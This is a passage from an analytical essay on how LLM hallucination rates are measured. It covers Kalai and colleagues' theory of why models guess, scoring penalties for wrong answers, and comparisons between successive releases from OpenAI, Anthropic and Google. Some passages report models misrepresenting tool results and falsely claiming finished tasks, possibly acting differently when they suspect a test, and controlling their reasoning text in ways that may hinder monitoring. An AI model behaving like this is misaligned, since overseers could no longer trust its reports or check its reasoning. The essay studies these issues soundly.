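Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for testing without tools. They argue that a poorly calibrated model will search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should. Searching well also takes knowledge, such as what an unfamiliar acronym might stand for. They support this with an example from a chat application but don't measure it.

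Some users describe the same problem. In the June discussion, the commenter reinitctxoffset attributed nearly all hallucination to models that waver over whether to search. Another user, oshrimpton, complained that coding agents "just fabricate facts about codebases", though an agent can usually check such facts by opening the files. These are anecdotes, but both concern models that could look things up.

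The disagreement depends on which questions a model answers without searching. If a model searches on a share *s* of questions, with an error rate of *e*₁ on those and *e*₀ on the rest, its overall error rate is *s* × *e*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *e*₀. A closed-book test measures errors on all the questions, including those for which the model would have searched. If a model searched whenever it lacked an answer, *e*₀ would be close to zero, however badly it did on the closed-book test.

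Artificial Analysis could test this by running AA-Omniscience with search available and recording when each model used it. If GPT-5.5 made few errors on the questions it answered without searching, tedsanders would be largely right. Many errors on those questions would suggest that the problem found in the closed-book test also affects ordinary use.

### What a report has to state

For someone else to reproduce a hallucination rate, the report has to give:

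- the exact version of the model, the date of the test and the company that ran the model;
- the full prompt, including any system prompt and any invitation to abstain;
- the reasoning effort, the temperature and the number of runs;
- the tools available to the model and how often it used them;
- the share of questions that it refused or another model answered, and how the tester scored them;
- the questions or a public sample of them, the grader and its instructions, and the number of correct, partially correct and wrong answers and abstentions.

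## Theory of guessing and abstaining

A model's default hallucination rate, even when fully documented, doesn't show why the model declined certain questions. Training may have taught it to withhold doubtful answers, or only to answer less often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues) offers a theory of why pretraining produces false answers and why many remain after later training. It also proposes a way to check whether a model's abstentions depend on its confidence. A revised version with experiments appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

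### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model can be used to classify texts as valid or invalid, and that its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when classifying it. A base model will therefore generate false statements where they are hard to tell apart from valid ones.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts *V* and errors *E*, with "I don't know" counted as valid. Assume that the training text contains no errors at all. The judge then works in three steps:

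1. Assemble test items, half of them valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half of them errors picked uniformly at random.
2. Look up the probability that the base model gives to each item.
3. Label the item valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise.

Let *err* be the probability that the base model generates an error, and *err*ᵢᵢᵥ the share of test items that the judge labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The theorem is:

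*err* ≥ 2 × *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those same texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the error's 1/(2|*E*|) share of the test items.

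If the judge rejects valid texts that make up a share *b* of the training text, those rejections account for *b*/2 of the test items. The model must generate texts below the threshold with a probability of at least *b* − δ. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts can supply at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and the rest must come from errors.

For example, suppose that a person's birthday is missing from the training data, that texts about birthdays always give a date, and that the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Every date's probability is then below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them. Because it rejects the true date too, it is wrong on half of the test items. There are two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's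 error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

### Why the bound does not cover models that abstain

If the model instead replies "I don't know" every time, it makes no errors, although the judge still rejects the true date and is wrong on half of the items. This reply never occurs in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because it rewards a model for giving high probability to text that actually occurs. If the texts above the threshold had too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would improve the model's fit, and if they had too little, scaling them up would. Once no small rescaling of this kind improves the fit, δ is close to zero. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining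 and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

The title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is easy to misread. Calibration usually means that a model is right about as often as its confidence implies. Here, δ measures how far the model's output departs from the training text at one threshold. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can be well calibrated in the usual sense and still have a large δ, because people rarely write down what they don't know.

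Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They point out that a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it were programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for a released model's default hallucination rate.

### Facts that appear once in training

Birthdays are an example of what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so that learning a thousand of them doesn't help to predict the next. For these, the bound depends on the singleton rate *sr*, the number of facts stated exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples *N*. With a probability of at least 99%:

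*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

That summary is approximate in two ways. First, the singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If the data mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two other birthdays once each, two of the three people are singletons, but the singleton rate is only 2 out of 10. Second, the correction terms matter for small collections. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

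The bound relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once roughly equals the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20 out of 100 bird sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, a high singleton rate indicates that many questions will concern facts missing from the training data. Even a model that had memorised everything it saw would have to guess or abstain on those questions, so the bound does not imply that models forget facts they have seen once.

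Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data has no errors, that each fact is stated in only one way, and that questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. They expect more errors under real conditions. But they also assume that facts are arbitrary, so the singleton rate could overstate the errors on facts that have some pattern. For example, a model that knows where someone grew up can often guess their native language.

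Errors can also be common where the singleton rate is low. For example, models often invent references, even though websites, CVs and other papers mention most publications repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They illustrate this kind of failure with an old type of model that chose each word based only on the previous two. It could not tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of", so it would be wrong at least half the time on an equal mix of the two, however much text it had seen.

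### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining left it guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing has the higher average score whenever *q* is above zero, even if the model picks a birthday at random and *q* is 1/365.

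"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' chats on a ten-point scale. Under its scoring instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

Such grading can rank the model with more false answers higher, as accuracy did with Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku on AA-Omniscience.

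### The penalty that matches a confidence threshold

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting *L* points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* points on average, and abstaining still earns zero. Answering is worthwhile when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, the tester sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives:

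*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. The table gives the average points from answering:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer under the smaller penalty and abstain under the larger one. A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention, one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

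No single confidence threshold for answering suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false figure for how much weight a lift can carry. One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to have the model state its confidence *c*, then score it as if it had answered at every threshold below *c* and abstained at every threshold above. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives each threshold *t* a weight *w*(*t*). The score is the integral of *w*(*t*) from 0 to *c* if the answer is right, and minus the integral of *w*(*t*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) over the same range if it is wrong. If the weights are positive, the model maximizes its expected score by stating its true confidence.

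### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Many tests apply penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues instead put the scoring rule in the prompt and ask the same questions under several thresholds. A model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. (The definition in the 2025 paper has the inequality the wrong way round, evidently by mistake.)

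Behavioural calibration concerns whether a model gives an answer at all, rather than whether its stated confidence is accurate. A model that always gave a false answer with a stated confidence of 0% would have no calibration error, but a grader that ignored the stated confidence would count every answer as a hallucination.

Testing a model at different stated penalties for wrong answers reveals more about a trained habit of abstaining than a single default run does. One model might learn to decline every question about an obscure person, and another to decline when it doubts its answer. Both could abstain on 40% of a test. As the confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the first model will keep declining the same questions, while the second will also decline others it is less sure about.

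Adding the scoring rule is a mitigation, so the results aren't default hallucination rates. A model may also fail because it handles the instruction badly, even if its abstentions depend on its confidence when the instruction is worded differently.

For the *Nature* article, the researchers tested four released models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They used default settings and compared ordinary questions with questions that stated a credit for abstaining. The scores below subtract one point for each wrong answer and are averages per question:

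| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they were given the rule, and with one exception they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score means that the share of attempted answers that were right was below the threshold. For example, when the prompt called for more than 90% confidence, fewer than 90% of attempted answers were right.

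GPT-4o erred in the other direction in a different experiment. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones. The prompt told the model to consult an all-knowing "oracle" if its confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate. But for answers with a confidence of 80%, it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. (The researchers estimated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the options when it could not abstain.)

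The two experiments differ in their models, question formats and instructions, so they don't show that newer models guess more readily. An offer of expert help also makes abstaining more attractive than a plain "I don't know" does.

Kumaran and colleagues found that how often Google's Gemma 3 27B abstains can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained on under 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and on only about a third at higher thresholds. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A tester who had used only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma could hardly adjust its abstentions.

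### Error against the share of questions answered

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. To draw an error-coverage curve, a tester ranks a model's answers from most to least confident, keeps the top 10%, 20% and so on, and plots the share of wrong answers among those kept. The error rate starts low and rises with coverage if confidence predicts which answers are right, and stays flat if it doesn't.

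A default run gives only one point on this plot, and that point can lie above the curve if the model's abstentions don't follow its confidence. Stating different confidence thresholds in the prompt can give more points. Telling the model to answer every question gives the right-hand end, where coverage is 100%.

Imagine two models that each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and abstain on 400. Every score based on these counts is the same for both. The tester then makes each model answer the 400 questions it had declined:

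| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Default run: right, wrong, abstained | 500, 100, 400 | 500, 100, 400 |
| Correct among the 400 forced answers | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong among the 400 forced answers | 360 | 200 |
| Error rate at 60% coverage | 17% | 17% |
| Error rate at 100% coverage | 46% | 30% |

Model A abstained very selectively, avoiding nine false answers for every correct one it withheld. Model B could answer more questions correctly, but it withheld one correct answer for every false one it avoided. If Model B had abstained at random, its withheld answers would have been right as often as its given ones, so about 333 of the 400 would have been correct, rather than half. Model B is therefore somewhat selective, but much more reluctant to answer than Model A.

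Whether B abstains too much depends on the penalty for errors. If each withheld answer had a 50% chance of being right, B should have withheld them all at a confidence threshold of 0.9 and given them all at 0.4. If half of the withheld answers were nearly certain to be right and the rest had almost no chance, B should have given the nearly certain ones at both thresholds. Running B at several stated thresholds could help distinguish these possibilities.

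The same default table can also result from different effects of training. Suppose a trained-in mitigation caused all 400 abstentions in each model and changed nothing else. The share of questions answered wrongly without the mitigation, *H*₀, would be 46% for A and 30% for B, while the share with it, *H*₁, is 10% for both. The mitigation would have lowered the share of wrong answers by 36 percentage points for A and 20 for B. In practice, a forced answer only approximates what a model without the mitigation would have said, because that model might also abstain sometimes, and training can change the answers themselves.

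Kalai and colleagues ran something close to a forced-answer test on SimpleQA. They gave two small OpenAI models a prompt with no penalty for errors and an instruction to guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
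| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini resembles model A. When it had to guess, its abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points and its correct answers rose by about 6. If its other answers stayed much the same, only around 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default. When both models had to guess, they were wrong about equally often, so GPT-5-mini's much lower default error rate came almost entirely from declining questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong.

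GPT-4o was closer to model B in the multiple-choice experiment. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to choose an option. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If it favored the same options in both runs, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 69% of those it gave.

That comparison is rough, because the model's preferred option changed in 18% of cases and a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. A model can therefore abstain based on its confidence and still withhold many correct answers.

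### Objections to the theory

Kalai and colleagues argue that better knowledge and web search don't remove the incentive to guess. They point out that some questions have no answer that anyone can find, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails. This is correct, but a model needs to guess only when it can't find the answer, so the problem shrinks as unanswerable questions become a smaller share of what people ask.

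Benchmark grading is a less certain explanation for why hallucinations persist. The review of ten benchmarks shows that an incentive to guess exists, but it does not measure how strongly that incentive affected any particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy cannot have been the company's only goal.

The *Nature* article supports the incentive argument with an experiment on an added mitigation. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Subtracting the published scores from the accuracies gives the share of wrong answers:

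| Model | Accuracy | With check | Wrong answers | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every nonzero penalty. The score also improved at a penalty of zero, but there the researchers replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

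Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers, partial answers and how serious an error is. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories a "false trichotomy", though still better than two. For long answers, they suggest a response-level rate, which counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one with ten.

There is also a practical objection. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model on prompts with stated thresholds did not make its abstentions follow them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) responds with a different training method meant to fix this. The failure counts against that way of training models, but stated thresholds can still be used to test them.

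Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that matters most for default rates, which is that users rarely state a threshold. A model could follow every stated penalty and still guess freely when the prompt mentions none.

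## Comparisons between successive released models

A lower default hallucination rate in a new model than in the one it replaces is the most common evidence for trained-in mitigations, because anyone with access to both models can collect it. But developers change many things between releases, and the drop in the rate combines the effects of all of them, so the drop alone doesn't show how much came from better training against hallucination.

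### The version that nobody releases

Let *H*ₚ be the rate of the older model. As before, *H*₁ and *H*₀ are the new model's rates with and without the new mitigation. Then:

*H*ₚ − *H*₁ = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) + (*H*ₚ − *H*₀)

The left side is the observed change. The first bracket is the effect of the mitigation, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. Outsiders can measure *H*ₚ and *H*₁, but *H*₀ is the rate for a model that the developer may never have trained and has little reason to release.

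Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 20% between releases. If *H*₀, the new model's rate without the mitigation, is 38%, the mitigation accounts for 18 of the 20 points. If *H*₀ is 20%, the mitigation had no effect. If *H*₀ is 50%, it removed 30 points, more than the whole observed drop, because the rest of the training made the model guess more. Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong grading gives a reason to take this last case seriously. For the same reason, a mitigation can work even when the rate stays flat from one release to the next.

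The older model usually has mitigations too, in which case comparing the releases can show, at best, the effect of what the developer added or changed.

### Knowledge and willingness: o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini

In OpenAI's web article on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA:

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
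| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The conditional hallucination rate fell from 99% to 33%. Since every response is right, wrong or an abstention, a fall in wrong answers must mean more right answers or more abstentions. Wrong answers fell by 49 percentage points, abstentions rose by 51 and right answers fell by 2.

A model that abstains might be able to answer more questions correctly than its accuracy shows, so two models with similar accuracy may differ in how many they could answer. If a model had to answer every question and kept the answers it already gave, its accuracy would be at least its current accuracy and at most that figure plus its abstention rate. That range is 24% to 25% for o4-mini and 22% to 74% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The default run therefore doesn't establish whether the newer model could answer slightly fewer questions correctly than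 the older one or far more.

In the forced-answer test, GPT-5-mini, apparently the same model under the name programmers use, did about as well as o4-mini. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the newer model declining to answer when it was allowed to.

The newer model's abstentions were also well chosen. It declined 52% of the questions and still answered 22% correctly. If o4-mini had declined the same share at random, its accuracy would have dropped from 24% to about 12%.

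OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists reducing hallucinations as an aim of training. Kalai and colleagues also cite the company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, under which expressing uncertainty is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute o4-mini's higher error rate to guessing when uncertain, but they do not identify the training step that stopped its successor from doing the same.

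### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol". On AA-Omniscience, Astra's conditional rate was 51% and Sol's 92%, both at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Astra's accuracy at 63%, so Sol's must have been about 59%. The other figures follow:

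| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 63% |
| Wrong | about 38% | about 19% |
| Abstained or partly right | about 3% | about 18% |
| Possible accuracy if forced to answer | 59% to 62% | 63% to 81% |

As the conditional rate fell 41 points, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell about 19 points. The share answered correctly rose 4 points, and the combined share of abstentions and partial answers rose 15.

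Unlike the comparison of small models, this one shows some gain in knowledge, because the two ranges in the last row do not overlap. The gain could be anywhere between one and 22 points, but it is unlikely to explain the abstentions. If Astra had declined questions regardless of its chance of being right, it would have needed to know the answers to about 77% of all the questions to get 63% right. It is more plausible that Astra declined mostly questions it would have got wrong than that it learned so much in one release.

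The apparent effect of mitigations depends heavily on which model is the starting point. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous release, answered about 37% of questions wrongly, almost the same share as Sol. However, GPT-5.5 ran at a slightly lower effort setting, and Artificial Analysis changed its grader between the two tests. OpenAI was presumably working to reduce hallucination throughout. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Sol would have suggested that this work achieved nothing, while comparing Sol with Astra suggests that it halved the number of false answers.

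OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's "most aligned" and says it better understands what users intend. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% in OpenAI's own testing. These outcomes are consistent with new training against false answers, but also with a more general improvement.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later. According to Anthropic's September system card, the final version of Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1, on the public questions from AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

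The published text gives no percentages for the three grades, but the near-constant net score limits what can have happened. Right and wrong answers must have risen by nearly the same amount. Suppose that each rose by 4 points, so that abstentions fell by 8. At least two different changes would produce this result:

- Mythos 5.1 knew no more than Mythos 5. It answered eight questions in every hundred that Mythos 5 had declined, and got half of them right.
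- Mythos 5.1 had learned the answers to four of those questions, and it guessed wrongly on four others that Mythos 5 would have declined.

One possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 has a lower threshold for answering and gets about half of the additional answers right. Another is that it knows more but is worse at judging when to decline to answer. Requiring both models to answer every question would distinguish the two, because Mythos 5.1 would be expected to have higher accuracy only if the second explanation is correct.

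Whether the change counts as a step backwards depends on the penalty for wrong answers. In the net score, four more right answers and four more wrong ones cancel out. With the nine-point penalty that matches a 90% confidence threshold, the same change would lower the score by 32 points per hundred questions. The conditional rate also rises, because there are more wrong answers among fewer responses that are not correct.

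The same system card also reports an improvement. Anthropic had other models run about 4,100 test investigations of each Claude model to look for bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented the contents of files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less often than previous models, and it made fewer false claims to have finished a task. The model therefore guessed more readily about facts but made up less about material in its context, so no single value of *H*ₚ − *H*₁ describes both changes.

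Anthropic describes the training of Mythos 5.1 only in general terms. The company used public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then post-trained the model to match the values in Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic does not mention hallucination in that description or say why Mythos 5.1 abstains less. It may have loosened an earlier mitigation on purpose, although excessive caution was not an obvious fault to correct. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release, reports that Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

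Scores from different testers should also be compared with caution. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, while Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, a net score of 43, or 0.43 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's figure is based on 600 public questions from the original 6,000, and that selection gives it a margin of about 6 points in either direction, which is too small to explain the 14-point gap. Other possible explanations are fallback to other Claude models, which may have lowered Fable's score, and Anthropic's use of three grades for answers rather than four. The gap between these two scores for the same weights is much larger than the gap between Anthropic's scores for two successive models.

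### Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Google's models show the largest fall of the four cases, in two steps. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led AA-Omniscience at its launch in November 2025, mainly because of its accuracy, with a net score of only 13. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives its conditional rate as 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a few months later, had a rate 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon reached 15%.

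A leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in early 2026 has accuracies of 56% and 55% for the two older models, and Artificial Analysis gives 50% for Argon. Approximate shares of all questions follow from these:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 56% | 55% | 50% |
| Wrong | 39% | 23% | 8% |
| Abstained or partly right | 5% | 22% | 42% |
| Possible accuracy if forced to answer | 56% to 61% | 55% to 77% | 50% to 92% |

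From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by 16 points and right answers by only 1. OpenAI's small models show the same pattern slightly more clearly. From 3.1 Pro to Argon, wrong answers fell by another 15 points, but right answers fell by 5, a loss of about one correct answer for every three wrong answers avoided.

Argon may have lost those answers because it has become very cautious and withholds answers it could give correctly, or because it has less knowledge than its predecessor. Its possible results if forced to answer span such a wide range that the default results cannot show which explanation is right. Withheld answers give little evidence of a model's knowledge, so the more effective this kind of mitigation is, the harder it is to check whether knowledge also changed.

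The next release partly reversed the trend. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the hallucination rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The current leaderboard from Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4%, but that is at medium reasoning effort, while the company's launch results for Carbon were at high effort. If Huxiu's figure is for high effort, both numbers can be right, and Carbon hallucinated more at high effort than at medium. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that at high effort Carbon had the best score of any model on AA-Omniscience. Carbon therefore probably gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than Argon, much as Mythos 5.1 did compared with Mythos 5.

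Google has published less about its methods than about its results. The article on Gemini 3 Pro lists the model's size, architecture details and training methods as undisclosed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training among its safety and security mitigations, a category that could include much besides hallucination.

### Rival explanations for a lower rate

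Sampling error is the easiest explanation to rule out. With several thousand questions, the margin of error on the share of wrong answers is little more than one percentage point, and three of the four comparisons show changes of 15 points or more. The fourth, between the net scores of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, could be due to chance.

**More or newer training data.** A newer model that has learned more facts should correctly answer some questions that the older model got wrong. If accuracy barely changes while abstentions rise by 50 points, new facts are not the main cause of the drop in wrong answers. Testers can also compare the models only on questions about events from before both models' training data ended. On AA-Omniscience, this would remove very few questions, because almost all of them concern older facts.

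New data can also change how willing a model is to answer, which accuracy does not measure. Anthropic's training mix includes text written by other models. If those models often declined to answer, a new model could learn to do the same, even if nobody intended it as a mitigation. Outsiders would see the same rise in abstentions as if the model had been deliberately trained to abstain.

Astra may be a larger model than Sol. Developers seldom disclose the size of their leading models, but Astra's price per word is 2.5 times Sol's, which may indicate a larger model, although companies set prices for other reasons too. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not reliably have lower conditional rates, so greater size could well explain Astra's 4 additional points of accuracy but probably not its abstentions.

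**Changed questions or graders.** Gemini 4 Argon's conditional rate was 15% on the original AA-Omniscience and is 4% on version 1.1. Both figures are for high reasoning effort, so the 11-point drop is most likely due to the changed questions. Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's original 50% with Argon's current 4% would include those 11 points in the apparent improvement between the two models.

Part of the drop may have come from the faulty questions that Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected for the new version. Argon got only about 8% of the original questions wrong, fewer than 500, so a couple of hundred faulty questions among those would have inflated its rate considerably.

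A fair comparison runs both models on the same questions with the same grader. The comparison of Sol with Astra meets this standard reasonably well, because Artificial Analysis (2026) applied its new grader to all of its published results in August, a month before Astra came out. The comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Argon is less reliable, because the 88% figure and the 38-point fall both predate the new grader.

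Small differences in setup can change how often a model abstains. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions in one OpenAI experiment, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% in another. If these are the same model, the 11-point difference came from the prompt, the settings or the date.

If test questions leaked into a model's training data, they would mainly raise its accuracy, since a model that has memorised an answer will tend to give it rather than abstain. Leakage is therefore a poor explanation for the abstentions of Astra or Argon. It is more plausible for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic tested it on the public questions, which had been online since November 2025, and the model's training data runs to June 2026. Leakage could explain part of the gap between 0.57 and 0.43, and comparing public and private scores would help to show whether it does.

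A developer could also train a model on questions of the same kind without having seen the test. Training on thousands of short, obscure questions, with a reward for declining to answer, would teach the model to abstain on AA-Omniscience and perhaps nowhere else. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, because Artificial Analysis' main index gives credit for a low conditional rate. The company named lower hallucination as one source of Argon's higher index score.

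Astra also made fewer errors than Sol on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged, and it did better in the test that The Next Web reported. Although OpenAI ran both tests itself, the results make it unlikely that Astra's improvement is confined to short quiz questions, a possibility that keeping questions private cannot rule out.

General improvements, such as better reasoning or instruction-following, can also incidentally lead a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, early reasoning models, declined questions more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise when they did not know the answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on 1% of questions, so although reasoning may help a model to abstain well, it evidently does not ensure that the model abstains.

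Instruction-following is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Astra may have followed the AA-Omniscience prompt's invitation to abstain when Sol did not, which would fit OpenAI's description of Astra as better at understanding what users intend. If removing the invitation mostly closed the gap, users who never invite the model to abstain would see little of the improvement.

A model might be more careful when a prompt closely resembles an exam, as a bare question about an obscure court case does. Anthropic records how often a model speculates in writing that it may be in a test. Mythos 5.1 did so about as often as earlier Claude models, which is some evidence that a change in test recognition did not cause the change in its answers.

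The evidence is weak because a model can respond to signs that it is being tested without writing about them. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as a weak sign that the model may be harder to monitor. Standard test scores cannot settle the question, so testers would have to place the same factual questions inside ordinary-looking requests, such as a detail in a letter the user wants drafted, and see whether the newer model still declines where the older one guessed.

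### What a large rise in abstentions supports

Cases like OpenAI's small models are the best argument for comparing releases. Both models reason before they answer, and both belong to the same small class. The newer one declined to answer about half of the questions, and it would have got the overwhelming majority of those wrong. It had not learned more facts, since that would have raised its accuracy. Forgetting facts might have made it abstain more, but its accuracy did not drop, and the forced-answer test showed no loss of knowledge.

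Something in the model's training must have changed when it answers rather than abstains, unless different prompts or settings caused the change. OpenAI had already said it was trying to reduce hallucination. Even without the missing comparison model, a trained-in mitigation is the most likely explanation for most of the 51-point rise in abstentions. The step from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro supports a similar conclusion, but with less confidence, because Google has disclosed less and nobody has published a forced-answer test of the two models.

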